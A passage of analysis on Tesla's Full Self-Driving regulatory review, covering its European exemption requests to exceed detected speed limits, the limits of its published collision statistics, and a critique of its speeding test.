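A new profile on an unchanged network could easily fall within that request because it changes how the system functions, but it would have to relate to the suspected defect. The letter lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings, but not speeding. However, the definition also covers responses to traffic signs in general, and speed limits are usually posted on signs.

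### Tesla's European application

Tesla needs approval to sell FSD in Europe. Existing driver-assistance rules don't allow everything FSD does, so the company asks for five exemptions in its *Article 39* application. Four would let the car start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, do so on other roads, continue to do so while it is warning an inattentive driver, and take bends with more sideways acceleration. The fifth would sometimes let it exceed the speed limit it has detected, to match the surrounding traffic.

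A regulator can check whether a car exceeded a certain speed without knowing anything about its neural network, and a simple program can enforce the same limit. Tesla argues that its learned driving is incompatible with traditional, rules-based regulation. This may be true of rules about how the software reaches a decision, but it isn't true of speed limits.

None of the five exemption requests concerns a particular profile, so they don't settle whether the existing approval would cover a new profile that stayed within the exemptions. Tesla could argue that it would, because the car would do nothing the regulator hadn't already allowed. The regulator could reply that the safety evidence came from other settings.

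Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. It breaks these figures down by road type, period and whether FSD was driving, but not by speed profile, so the regulator has good reason to ask about the profiles. Tesla also acknowledges that drivers choose when to use FSD, which could bias the comparison.

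An average can hide a dangerous setting if few people use it. Suppose FSD has half the collision rate of manual driving in every profile except Mad Max, where its rate is 50% higher than manual driving. If Mad Max accounts for 5% of the miles, FSD as a whole still has 45% fewer collisions per mile than manual driving. These numbers are invented, and Mad Max may be much safer than that, but the published averages can't rule out a similar pattern. Neither can Tesla's October 2026 figure of one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD in North America, which nobody outside the company has audited.

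For the exemption on speed, Tesla examined 708 moments in Europe when FSD was driving above the detected limit with other traffic nearby. It excluded moments in slow traffic, which left 680. In all but 12 of these, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles.

Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected speed limits without causing excessive speeding. The test supports only part of this conclusion. The car usually stayed with the traffic, but Tesla doesn't report how many of the detected limits were wrong. If the detected limit was right and the traffic was speeding, a car that kept up was speeding too. The sample also leaves out empty roads, where the car has no traffic to follow and its speed may depend more on the profile.

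The blog EVANNEX reports that Sweden has pressed European regulators to block a wider release unless Tesla removes the ability to exceed posted speed limits, and that France raised the same concern. The blog suggests that removing the driver-set speed helps Tesla address these objections. This is unconvincing, because drivers report that the Standard and Hurry profiles exceed the limit without that setting, and Tesla's application asks for permission to exceed it.
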